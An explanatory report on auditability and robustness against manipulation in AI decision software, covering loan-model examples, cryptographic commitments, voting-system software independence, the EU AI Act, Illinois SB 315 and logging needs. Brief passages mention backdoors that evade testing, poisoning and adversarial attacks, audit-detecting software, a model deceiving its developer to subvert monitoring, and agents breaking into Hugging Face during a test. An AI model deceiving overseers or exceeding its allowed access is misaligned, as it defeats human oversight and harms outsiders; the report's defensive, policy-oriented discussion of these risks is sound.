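# Auditability and robustness against manipulation as requirements for transparent AI software

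## What do auditability and robustness against manipulation mean, and why are both asked for?

A system is auditable if an auditor, meaning someone who did not build it, can get enough reliable evidence to check claims about it. A system is robust against manipulation if it can keep giving proper results when people deliberately interfere with it to get improper ones. Banks and election offices faced both demands long before machine learning. AI software now faces them too because it helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or extra screening at the airport. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter by the philosopher Bostrom and the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky, gives an example of each requirement.

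Their example for auditability is a bank that uses a machine learning system to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because it deliberately kept race out of the data. Yet the approval rate for Black applicants has been falling, and when someone submits ten genuine applicants whom a separate panel of human judges found equally qualified, the system accepts the white applicants and rejects the Black ones. If there were five of each and the system approved five at random, that exact split would occur once in 252 tries on average, so the test is good evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't show what. An auditor who could inspect the system, which is easier with some types of model than others, might find that it uses address data to mark down applicants who were born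 or once lived in very poor areas, so that address acts as a proxy for race.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrated robustness with a machine vision system that scans airline luggage for bombs. A low error rate on ordinary bags would not be enough, because a smuggler can keep experimenting until a flaw turns up, such as a shape that stops the system from recognising a pistol next to it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky noted that this kind of robustness is "nearly the criterion" in information security, but that machine learning journals of the time seldom mentioned it.

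In both examples, the requirements come from the job the software does rather than from the technology. A robot arm that does not crush bystanders may be hard to program, but designing it raises no ethical questions beyond those raised by a flame-retardant sofa. But when software takes over cognitive work with a social side from people, it "inherits the social requirements". A loan officer had to apply the bank's rules evenly, show the file to an inspector and refuse bribes, and the reasons for those requirements still apply when a program replaces the officer. The chapter's list of requirements includes responsibility, transparency, auditability, incorruptibility and predictability. Predictability is included by analogy with the courts, which follow precedent partly so that people can write contracts knowing how judges will treat them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call the list a small sample,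 and it does not specify how much of each property is enough. Lawmakers have begun to specify this, including in the European Union's AI Act.

### Models, access and fingerprints

A model is a mathematical construct that turns input data into an output. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, and training is the process in which a computer adjusts those numbers to fit past examples. Imagine a loan model small enough to read:

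score = 0.5 × income in thousands − 20 × D

Here D is 1 for anyone who has ever lived in a listed poor district and 0 for everyone else, and the bank approves scores of 15 or more. Suppose two applicants each earn 50 thousand. The first has never lived in a listed district, so she scores 25 and gets the loan. The second grew up in one, so he scores 5 and is refused. The formula doesn't include race, but if D follows race closely, the outcome is the same as in the mortgage example. Running the finished model on a new application is called inference. Large neural networks have billions of weights instead of two, and few of them are as easy to interpret as the 20 in front of D.

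A model's provider is the organisation that builds or serves it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions. One organisation, such as a bank, can be both. Outsiders usually reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and get answers back. An auditor who can only send inputs and see outputs has black-box access. With white-box access, the auditor can also see the weights and the internal computations.

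Two tools from cryptography, hashes and digital signatures, recur in this field. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash whatever the file's size. Changing the 20 in the loan model to 19 would produce an entirely different hash. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given file, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A testing laboratory could sign a statement that it had examined the model with a certain hash, and anyone who later received a model could hash it and compare the result with the hash in the statement.

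A commitment is a published fingerprint that binds a party to a file without revealing it. A hash of the file alone may not hide its contents: if the file holds only "approve" or "reject", anyone can hash both words and see which matches. A commitment therefore mixes in a secret random value, the opening key. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article, compares the result to a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the contents from outside, and the party that sealed it cannot change them. Once that party hands over the file and the key, anyone can check that they match the commitment. The party can still refuse to hand them over, or may have committed to nonsense, in which case a court may assume the worst about the contents.

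### Auditability and its neighbours

In *AuditMAI*, Waltersdorfer, Ekaputra and colleagues (2024) define the auditability of AI in terms of the accurate and relevant material an auditor can obtain, such as documents, data and logs, to answer concrete questions. In one of their industrial projects, which concerned a platform where researchers analyse people's health data, one question was whether the software had run its consent check while collecting the data. A log entry can show this if nobody has altered it, but a policy document cannot.

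In *Audits for Trust*, Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) divide auditability into a claim specific enough to check, evidence for or against it, and a means of testing the claim against the evidence. A bank might claim, for example, that race plays no part in its decisions. The evidence would include the training data, the weights and the record of past decisions, and an auditor might test the claim by submitting matched applications through an API. Fernsel and colleagues applied this scheme to a tool in the learning platform Moodle that predicts which students will drop out of a course. Although anyone can read Moodle's source code, they found the tool's auditability limited because the documentation was incomplete, the monitoring was insufficient and test data were lacking.

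A system can be transparent, in the sense that its provider discloses a good deal about it, and still be hard to audit. It can also be auditable without being transparent, as when a bank opens its systems to a regulator in confidence and publishes nothing. Explainability means that people can get reasons for an output, such as "income too low". These reasons help an auditor, but the auditor has to check them too, because the true cause may be D.

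Accountability means that some person or organisation answers for the result. An audit can establish that a model wronged someone even if nobody answers for it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried about this in particular, because officials already avoid blame by relying on procedures that spread responsibility thinly, and an apparently disinterested machine could shield them even better. An official who could override the machine would be blamed for a bad override, and so has a motive to let its decision stand.

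### Why published code settles so little

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code, the obvious remedy for a secret decision rule, is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a process is fair.

It is insufficient for machine learning because the code contains the training method, not the rule that training produces. A reader of the bank's training program would find neither the 0.5 nor the 20. Readers can miss flaws in ordinary code too. Heartbleed, a security flaw that threatened most internet users, came from a common programming error in open code and went unnoticed for two years. Running a program instead of reading it is also limited, because a tester can try only some of the possible inputs and learns nothing certain about the rest. A backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, can go undetected through extensive testing.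 Part of the difficulty is mathematical. The logician H. G. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

Disclosure also doesn't show whether the published rule produced a particular decision. Consider a visa lottery with honest, public code. An official who wants a friend to win can run it repeatedly and announce only a run that the friend wins. If the friend has a 1 in 100 chance each time, 300 runs give a 95 per cent chance of at least one win, and a computer can do them quickly. The public code could have produced the announced result, so reading the code would not reveal the cheating. Disclosure can also do harm. If the tax authority published the signs of fraud it looks for, cheats would avoid them. If a lender published its records, it would expose other people's finances.

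Kroll and colleagues propose instead that the agency prove things about a rule that stays secret. The agency publishes three commitments, one each to the rule, the inputs in a case and the outcome. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed outcome, and reveals nothing else about the computation. For lotteries, the agency also has to draw its random numbers from a starting value that it could not choose or predict, so that it cannot rerun the draw until the friend wins.

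Such machinery ensures procedural regularity, Kroll and colleagues' term for decisions made under announced rules and applied consistently in each case, but it does not make the rules good. The bank could commit to its loan formula, including the district penalty, and prove that every rejection followed from it. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to their article, Kim (2017) argues that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes. Comparing outcomes cannot replace these tools either because, as Kroll and colleagues rightly point out, it seldom reveals why two applicants fared differently.

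### Where manipulation can enter

People can interfere with an AI system's inputs, its training, its records or the audit itself. The small loan model illustrates all four.

An applicant manipulates the inputs by leaving an old address off the form, which changes D from 1 to 0 and the score from 5 to 25. The smuggler with the odd-shaped object does the same to the luggage scanner. Someone can manipulate the training by, for instance, adding invented repayment histories to the file of past loans so that the computer calculates different weights. Records are vulnerable because a log is an ordinary file. Kroll and colleagues point out that someone with access can rewrite it to describe events that never took place, and that intruders commonly do so to hide their tracks. The audit can be manipulated too. Volkswagen designed engine software to defeat emissions tests, and a bank could similarly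 set the district penalty to zero whenever an application arrives from the auditor's account.

The applicant and the smuggler are outsiders, but the provider's own employees are best placed to rewrite the log or stage the audit. The system must therefore also resist manipulation by the party being audited, which is a less familiar requirement than keeping out intruders.

Auditability is worth little without robustness against manipulation. An auditor who relies on a forged log reaches conclusions about the forgery, not the system. An auditor who approves one set of weights on Monday has established nothing about a different set that the bank loads on Tuesday. Even if the weights stay the same, outsiders may find inputs that make the approved model produce whatever they want. Claims of robustness also depend on auditability, because an airport that cannot check whether a scanner resists attack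 has only the vendor's word.

### Software independence

Voting machines raised the same joint problem, but in a form simple enough to allow an exact criterion. After 2002, many American jurisdictions bought touch-screen machines that stored votes in memory and produced no paper. If the software recorded a vote for the wrong candidate, there was nothing to check the record against. *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposed that election authorities should prefer software-independent systems, in which an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in the election result.

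Rivest (2008), in the journal version of *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, tests whether a system is software-independent by asking whether an adversary who could secretly replace all of the software could change the winner without fear of detection. The adversary could do so with paperless touch screens, but not with paper ballots that voters mark and a scanner reads, because a hand count would expose the change. Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". In a strongly software-independent system, officials can also correct a detected error without holding the election again. Paper ballots allow this if the law accepts them as the official record.

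Detection may be probabilistic. In many of the cryptographic voting schemes that Rivest and Wack discuss, a voter has at least an even chance of catching an alteration to their vote. If someone alters ten votes and the ten voters check independently, the chance that none of them catches it is at most (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

Both papers explain why the usual assurances are not enough. Confirming that a machine runs the certified software does not show that the software is free of errors. Trial voting on election day ("parallel testing") would have to be very thorough to catch them. One machine that officials thought could store 10,000 votes stored only 3,000, so 4,400 votes were lost and part of the election had to be rerun. Rivest and Wack think parallel testing would probably have missed the fault. Malicious code might also receive a signal that a test is in progress. These objections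 apply almost unchanged to AI audits.

The principle became part of the official US guidelines for voting systems on 10 February 2021, in a version that also covers hardware faults. Rivest (2025) writes in *Evidence-Based Elections and Software Independence* that Americans now vote mostly on paper and that the scanner supplies only an "initial" outcome.

Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software Independence*, define software independence mathematically and identify gaps in the original wording. Let P[S] be the voting system with correct software S, P[S′] the same system with altered software, v the votes and a an audit procedure. On a weak reading, the system is software independent if, for every S′, either every possible run of P[S′] on v gives a result that P[S] could have given, or at least one run fails the audit a. Altered software with a hundred possible runs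 would meet this condition even if all of them produced the wrong winner and only one failed the audit. The stronger version requires every run with a wrong result to fail the audit.

The original wording also sets no penalty for false alarms, so a system that rejected every declared result would satisfy it. Jamroga and colleagues stress the difference between a verifiable system and a verified election. Detection must be possible through an audit that officials can afford and the law allows, and somebody must then carry out that audit. There is considerable evidence that voters rarely check what a machine prints for them.

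For AI, the corresponding requirement would be that no undetected change to a model, its data or its logs can cause an undetectable change in a decision or in an auditor's finding. The loan model would need evidence that the bank's software cannot rewrite, as paper ballots provide in an election. This evidence could consist of the applicant's own copy of the form, a signed decision letter, and a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights lodged with a regulator beforehand. An official entitled to open the commitment could recompute the score and compare it with the letter.

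The analogy fails in one respect. A careful hand count of sound ballots gives the correct election result, but recomputing a loan score only shows what the committed model produces, so a discriminatory model would pass. Software independence therefore provides roughly what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, and the ten matched applicants are still needed to test for discrimination.

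### The objection that people are opaque too

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, doubt that AI deserves special suspicion. They review evidence that human decisions have serious transparency problems, and they worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how much human decision makers can reveal. Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, restates the argument as two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision maker. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI. The first premise has considerable support, since the reasons people give for a decision are often rationalisations formed afterwards.

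Hill rejects the second, arguing that human opacity is stable and similar from person to person because human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments. AI systems, in Hill's view, change fast and differ in their data, programming and goals. A model may therefore develop new forms of discrimination and new ways of hiding them, whereas a loan officer's prejudice is predictable. Part of Hill's case rests on the fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity, which Hill accepts is open to doubt. The point about discrimination does not depend on that fear, but Hill supports it only with argument, not measurements.

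Software may not be inherently opaque. Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that algorithms are fundamentally understandable, and Kroll and colleagues had already observed that deploying a system nobody can interpret is itself a design decision. A bank that chose to deploy such a system can hardly use its opacity as an excuse.

In any case, the objection applies more to demands for explanation than to demands for auditability. An auditor can run a loan model twice on the same application, changing a single field. Nobody can do that with a loan officer, who would remember the first file, but that is no reason to skip the test on the model. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also ask for no higher standard than the human one, since their criteria already apply to people in such jobs, whose employers inspect their files and dismiss them for taking bribes.

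## What do laws, standards and company pledges now require?

The European Union and the state of Illinois have passed binding rules on auditability and robustness, but the main duties begin only in December 2027 and January 2028. Until then, outside audits of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, depend largely on company promises. Six American companies have told the White House that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The European rules on logging and robustness cover software such as a bank's loan model, while the Illinois law applies only to companies that train very large models.

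### The EU AI Act: logs and robustness

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are standalone systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including employment, education, law enforcement and, as the National Law Review notes, credit assessment.

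The duties for standalone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A bank that put its loan model into service in November 2027 and didn't change its design could therefore use it for years without meeting any of the duties. The clause does not specify whether retraining the model on new data counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

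Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The purpose is traceability, which means being able to link an output back to whatever produced it, in as much detail as suits the system's use. The logs must capture events that help identify risks and unplanned substantial modifications, and that help the provider and deployer monitor the system in operation.

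Only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, has a list of required log fields. The log must record the start and end times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. It need not record the model version, so an auditor could learn who confirmed a match without learning which model produced it. It also need not include the input for searches that found no match, which makes missed matches hard to study.

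The Act does not list what the loan model must log. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide, observes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A bank could store only the date, the applicant's number and the score, and argue that it had complied, but an auditor recomputing the score would also need the applicant's income, the value of D and the model version. Article 12 also does not require a tamper-evident log, which would let an auditor detect later deletions and alterations.

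Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Deployers have the same minimum, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*. Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. These rules set no similar requirement for employers. An employer whose hiring software rejects an applicant may delete the log after six months unless another law or the system's purpose requires longer, but a discrimination claim can easily take more than six months to reach a court.

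Robustness is the subject of Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to keep it up throughout their lifetime. Against errors, faults and inconsistencies, they must be "as resilient as possible", for instance by having a backup. They must also be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article names several attacks:

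- data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data;
- model poisoning, in which someone tampers with ready-made components used in training;
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks, which aim to extract protected information.

Providers have to include measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks "where appropriate".

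The phrase "unauthorised third parties" covers an intruder who adds fake repayment histories to the training file, but not the bank itself, so it does not cover a bank director who orders staff to switch off the district penalty for any application sent from the auditor's account. The Act deals with dishonest companies mainly by punishing them for giving false information to the authorities, which deters them only if the authorities are likely to find out.

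Providers would normally learn what "appropriate" means from harmonised standards, technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a provider follows one, the law presumes that its system complies. The recitals of the Omnibus, which set out the lawmakers' reasons, list delays in preparing these standards among the causes of a compliance burden "heavier than expected", and give no completion date. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness, which suggests that lawmakers had no settled measure to write into the Act. A system that meets the essential requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them.

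None of this gives an outside auditor a regular role. Under Article 43 of the Act, a provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance. AI in a regulated product may need an outside assessment under the law covering that product, but according to the Omnibus recitals, adding a high-risk AI system does not automatically trigger one.

### What the European Commission can inspect

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission says it has had the power to enforce the duties on providers of the most advanced models since 2 August 2026. These providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. Article 55 also requires them to test the model adversarially and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. Most of them have signed a voluntary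 code of practice that describes how to meet these duties.

Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model when the information it has gathered from the provider is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, which could go well beyond black-box access. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural rules extended this power to model weights and hosting infrastructure. But the Commission decides when to evaluate, so a provider that raises no suspicion may never be evaluated.

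The Omnibus added powers to inspect AI systems, not just models. They cover systems, such as chatbots, built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that made the model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions. Officials may enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The AI Office may order a company to give access to its system and preserve data, and may appoint outside auditors to help. A company that refuses an inspection risks a periodic penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. For a company with a turnover of €3.65 billion a year, or €10 million a day, the penalty could reach €500,000 for each day of refusal.

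The AI Act leaves a large gap before release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a provider puts a model or system on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It is debatable whether that exclusion would cover an internal test that goes wrong and harms outsiders, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform.

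### Illinois and the other states

Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also requires an annual audit, which the other two states' laws do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York City already requires a much narrower audit, which checks some hiring software for bias.

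The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model, trained on broad data, that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The total includes fine-tuning by the developer, so a model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in initial training and 3 × 10^25 in fine-tuning is covered, at 1.1 × 10^26. The audit requirement applies to developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

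From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", their own written protocol for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model or a model's help with a biological weapon, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by "internal or external parties". This rule therefore covers insiders, whereas Article 15 does not.

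From January 2028, or 90 days after first crossing the revenue threshold if that is later, a developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The Act does not mention access to the model's weights or a right to test the model. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

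The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, assess internal controls and set out the methods used. The developer must keep the full report while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and the copy it sends to the state is also redacted. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

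SB 315 also covers manipulation by the model itself. A developer must report certain incidents within 72 hours of having good grounds to believe that one has occurred. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers above the revenue threshold must also send Illinois summaries, every three months by default, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The Illinois rules therefore cover some activity before release that the EU Act leaves out.

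California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says the law trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies powers to verify their claims. SB 53 does not require an outside audit. In 2026 California also passed two laws about auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, 2026). Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend legislation, which could reach lawmakers early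 in 2027.

California will have a register of auditors, but its frontier law does not require developers to hire one. Illinois does require this, though it has no register and only a general requirement that auditors have "demonstrated competence".

### Bills in Congress and a pledge to the White House

Congress has passed no equivalent. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. OpenAI supports parts of the bill, according to *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (CBS News, September 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes two other major proposals. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three was law in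 early December.

Under an earlier discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), licensed verification organisations would check whether a developer had followed the rules, as in Illinois. They would also judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Illinois Act requires an auditor to report on compliance and internal controls, but not on whether the model is safe enough to release.

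SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord in September 2026, when it contained four commitments but no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines were added on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

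The pledges are voluntary. As published, they set no deadline for completing the audit, no criteria for it, no minimum level of access for the auditor and no duty to publish the findings. A company could meet its pledge by signing a contract with an auditor on 30 December, even if the auditor had not examined anything. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because the deadline for engaging an auditor falls a month before the one for the internal standards that the auditor might be expected to check.

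### Voluntary standards

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2023, offers organisations guidance on making AI systems trustworthy. It is voluntary, but the Transparency Coalition reports that state lawmakers use it as a baseline for binding standards.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI work. A company can pay a certification body to check that it meets them. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies. A 42001 certificate is evidence about how a company is run, so the bank could earn one and still use the loan model with its district penalty.

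| Instrument | Status | Records | Robustness | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Automatic logs, normally kept at least six months | "Appropriate" level, with named attacks | Mostly self-assessment |
| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Binding, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Notification and risk assessment | Adversarial testing, adequate cybersecurity | When the Commission chooses |
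| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, audits from 1 January 2028 | Framework, incident reports, audit report | Set by the developer's own framework | Every year |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Framework and incident reports | Set by the developer's own framework | None |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Binding | None for developers | None | Standards and a register for auditors |
| Virginia HB 797 | Binding, but orders only a study | None | None | Possible licensing of auditors |
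| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Not settled | No binding federal safety standard | Independent audits |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Timetable for safety controls | Minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Documented processes | No pass mark | Optional certification under 42001 |

### Which duties could an engineer check?

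An engineer with access to the bank's servers could check within a day whether the loan system writes its log automatically and whether the oldest entries go back six months. For a face recognition system, the engineer could check whether the log contains the four required fields. Training records would show whether a model's training had used more than 10^26 operations, and a developer's website would show whether the developer had published its audit summary within 30 days.

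These checks show that a record exists or that something happened on time. A compliance guide to Article 15 from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS includes similar yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. A provider could answer yes even if its system failed those tests badly.

Robustness is much harder to check because there is no agreed measure. Suppose the luggage scanner from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example misses a pistol 2 per cent of the time when someone packs the bag at random. A laboratory that scans each bag once will report that the scanner finds 98 per cent of pistols. A second laboratory imitates a smuggler by repacking each bag up to 100 times, and counts the scanner as beaten if any arrangement hides the pistol. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the scanner catches all 100 is 0.98^100, or about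 13 per cent. With ten attempts, it would be 82 per cent. Article 15 does not specify which of these three figures for the same scanner must be "appropriate".

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) distinguish non-adversarial robustness, which concerns unintended changes such as new kinds of luggage, from adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks. This is also the difference between the two laboratories. Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both robustness and cybersecurity, and a gap between its legal terms and those of machine learning research.

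American drafting has a similar problem. The House discussion draft defines adversarial robustness as the "degree" to which a model can withstand the exploitation of a vulnerability, but gives no scale for measuring it. It treats risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 million but might cause $1 billion of damage. An auditor who puts the chance of damage at 1 per cent gets an expected loss of $10 million and approves the model. Another who puts it at 10 per cent gets $100 million and rejects it. Neither could prove the other wrong, because there are hardly any records of such disasters on which to base an estimate. In Illinois, "substantially complied" and "reasonably necessary" also call for judgement, but auditors and courts have long experience with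 such phrases, which mostly concern documents and conduct.

### The case for flexible wording, and the case against

Singer and colleagues give the main reason for leaving rules open. AI changes so quickly that lawmakers who act early may entrench ineffective policies, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that requires companies to disclose their practices can produce the evidence for stricter rules later. Article 15 also has to cover scanners, loan models and exam-marking software, and no single robustness score would suit them all. A fixed public test can also make cheating easier, as when Volkswagen's engine software detected emissions tests and fully applied its pollution controls only during them.

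Another reason for caution is that it "remains notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). If lawmakers had written a poor test into the AI Act, providers might have spent years training their systems to pass it.

Flexible wording lets a company write much of the rules by which others judge it. Illinois penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, so a developer that promises to run 10,000 attacks before each release takes a legal risk that a rival avoids by promising "appropriate testing". The Illinois Act requires every framework to cover ten topics, and a state official or a journalist can compare the published versions, but it sets no minimum level of detail. An auditor who checks compliance with a vague framework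 will therefore have little to report.

Vague requirements have also caused problems for companies. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the standards meant to explain them were not ready, so providers faced legal duties without knowing what would satisfy them. The people those duties were meant to protect, including rejected loan applicants, must wait another 16 months.

Flexibility is much easier to justify for pass marks than for test reports. Nobody knows what share of attacks a loan model or a scanner should withstand, and a number fixed in 2026 could soon be outdated. But lawmakers could already require a provider to publish the attacks it tried, the number of attempts allowed for each and the share that succeeded, much as Article 12 lists what a face recognition log must contain. Another laboratory could then repeat the test, and a provider that had scanned each bag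 only once would have to disclose that.

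## What must be recorded so that an AI decision can be reconstructed?

The EU AI Act does not specify what a loan model must log. One way to draw up a list is to work backwards from a refusal letter, noting at each step what an auditor would need to reach the same result.

### One loan refusal, traced backwards

For example, a bank refuses an applicant on 3 March. He earns 50 thousand, grew up in a district listed as poor, and scored 5 when the bank required 15. He complains a year later.

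The auditor first has to match his letter to a decision in the log and find out whether a person changed the outcome. If a loan officer overrode the model, recomputing the score would not explain the outcome. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, suggests that agencies log who modified a system, under what authority and for what reason. The log needs the same three details for an override, plus the outcome that the officer replaced.

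If nobody intervened, the auditor next checks the cut-off of 15, a configuration setting that the bank can change without changing the model. If the bank raised it from 5 to 15 on 1 March, the same application would have succeeded in February, so the log must identify the settings in force on the day of the decision.

The record should include the model file's hash as well as its version name, because staff can save two different files as "loan model 7". If someone switched the files, the new file's hash would differ from the logged one. A logged hash does not prove that the file with that hash produced the score. Proving that requires other methods.

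The model received two numbers, 50 and 1, rather than an address or a payslip. Other software had produced them from the form, partly by looking up his addresses in the list of poor districts. If the bank took his old district off that list in June, today's code would set D to 0 and give him 25, and the refusal would look like a mistake. The bank therefore has to keep the versions of the code and of any list it consulted. It also has to keep the input both as he submitted it and as the model received it, since comparing the two would reveal a conversion error, such as a monthly income entered as an annual one.

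With these records, an auditor can reproduce the result of 5 but cannot explain why the penalty is 20 instead of 10. To explain the penalty, the auditor also needs the version of the training data, the training code and the training settings. These settings include the random seed, which is the starting number for the program's random choices. Without the seed, a second training run may produce different weights.

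Few developers seem to log much of this. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used software libraries for fairness, privacy, explainability or security. They sampled 340 of the projects' 2,937 logging statements, the lines of code that write to a log. Of these, 249 (73.2 per cent) recorded no metric, only general information such as debugging messages. Another 48 recorded training settings, 17 recorded performance figures such as accuracy, and 15 recorded weights. Some developers calculated fairness measures but did not log them, and one credit-risk project saved them in a separate file.

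Foalem and colleagues also emailed 2,735 contributors and received 22 replies, a response rate of 0.8 per cent. All but one of the 22 agreed that logging for fairness is vital to audits, yet none reported recording measures of individual fairness, which test whether a model treats similar people alike. The sample is too small to prove much. The evidence from the code is stronger, although open-source projects may differ from a bank's live systems. The study also counted metrics, so a log line recording which model version had loaded could fall under "no metric" even if an auditor needed that information.

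### When an agent makes the decision

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in steps and uses other software along the way. The agent reads the form, looks up the lending policy, requests a credit report, has a second agent check the applicant's addresses, and refuses the loan. Everything on the loan model's list still applies, and the bank must also keep:

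- the system prompt, which contains the bank's standing instructions to the model and can change the outcome even if the weights stay the same;
- the full text of every document the agent retrieved, because a link may lead to a newer version of the policy a year later;
- every tool call, meaning each request the agent sent to other software, with its parameters and the result;
- the sampling settings;
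- every delegation, including the request to the second agent, the answer, and this whole list again for the second agent.

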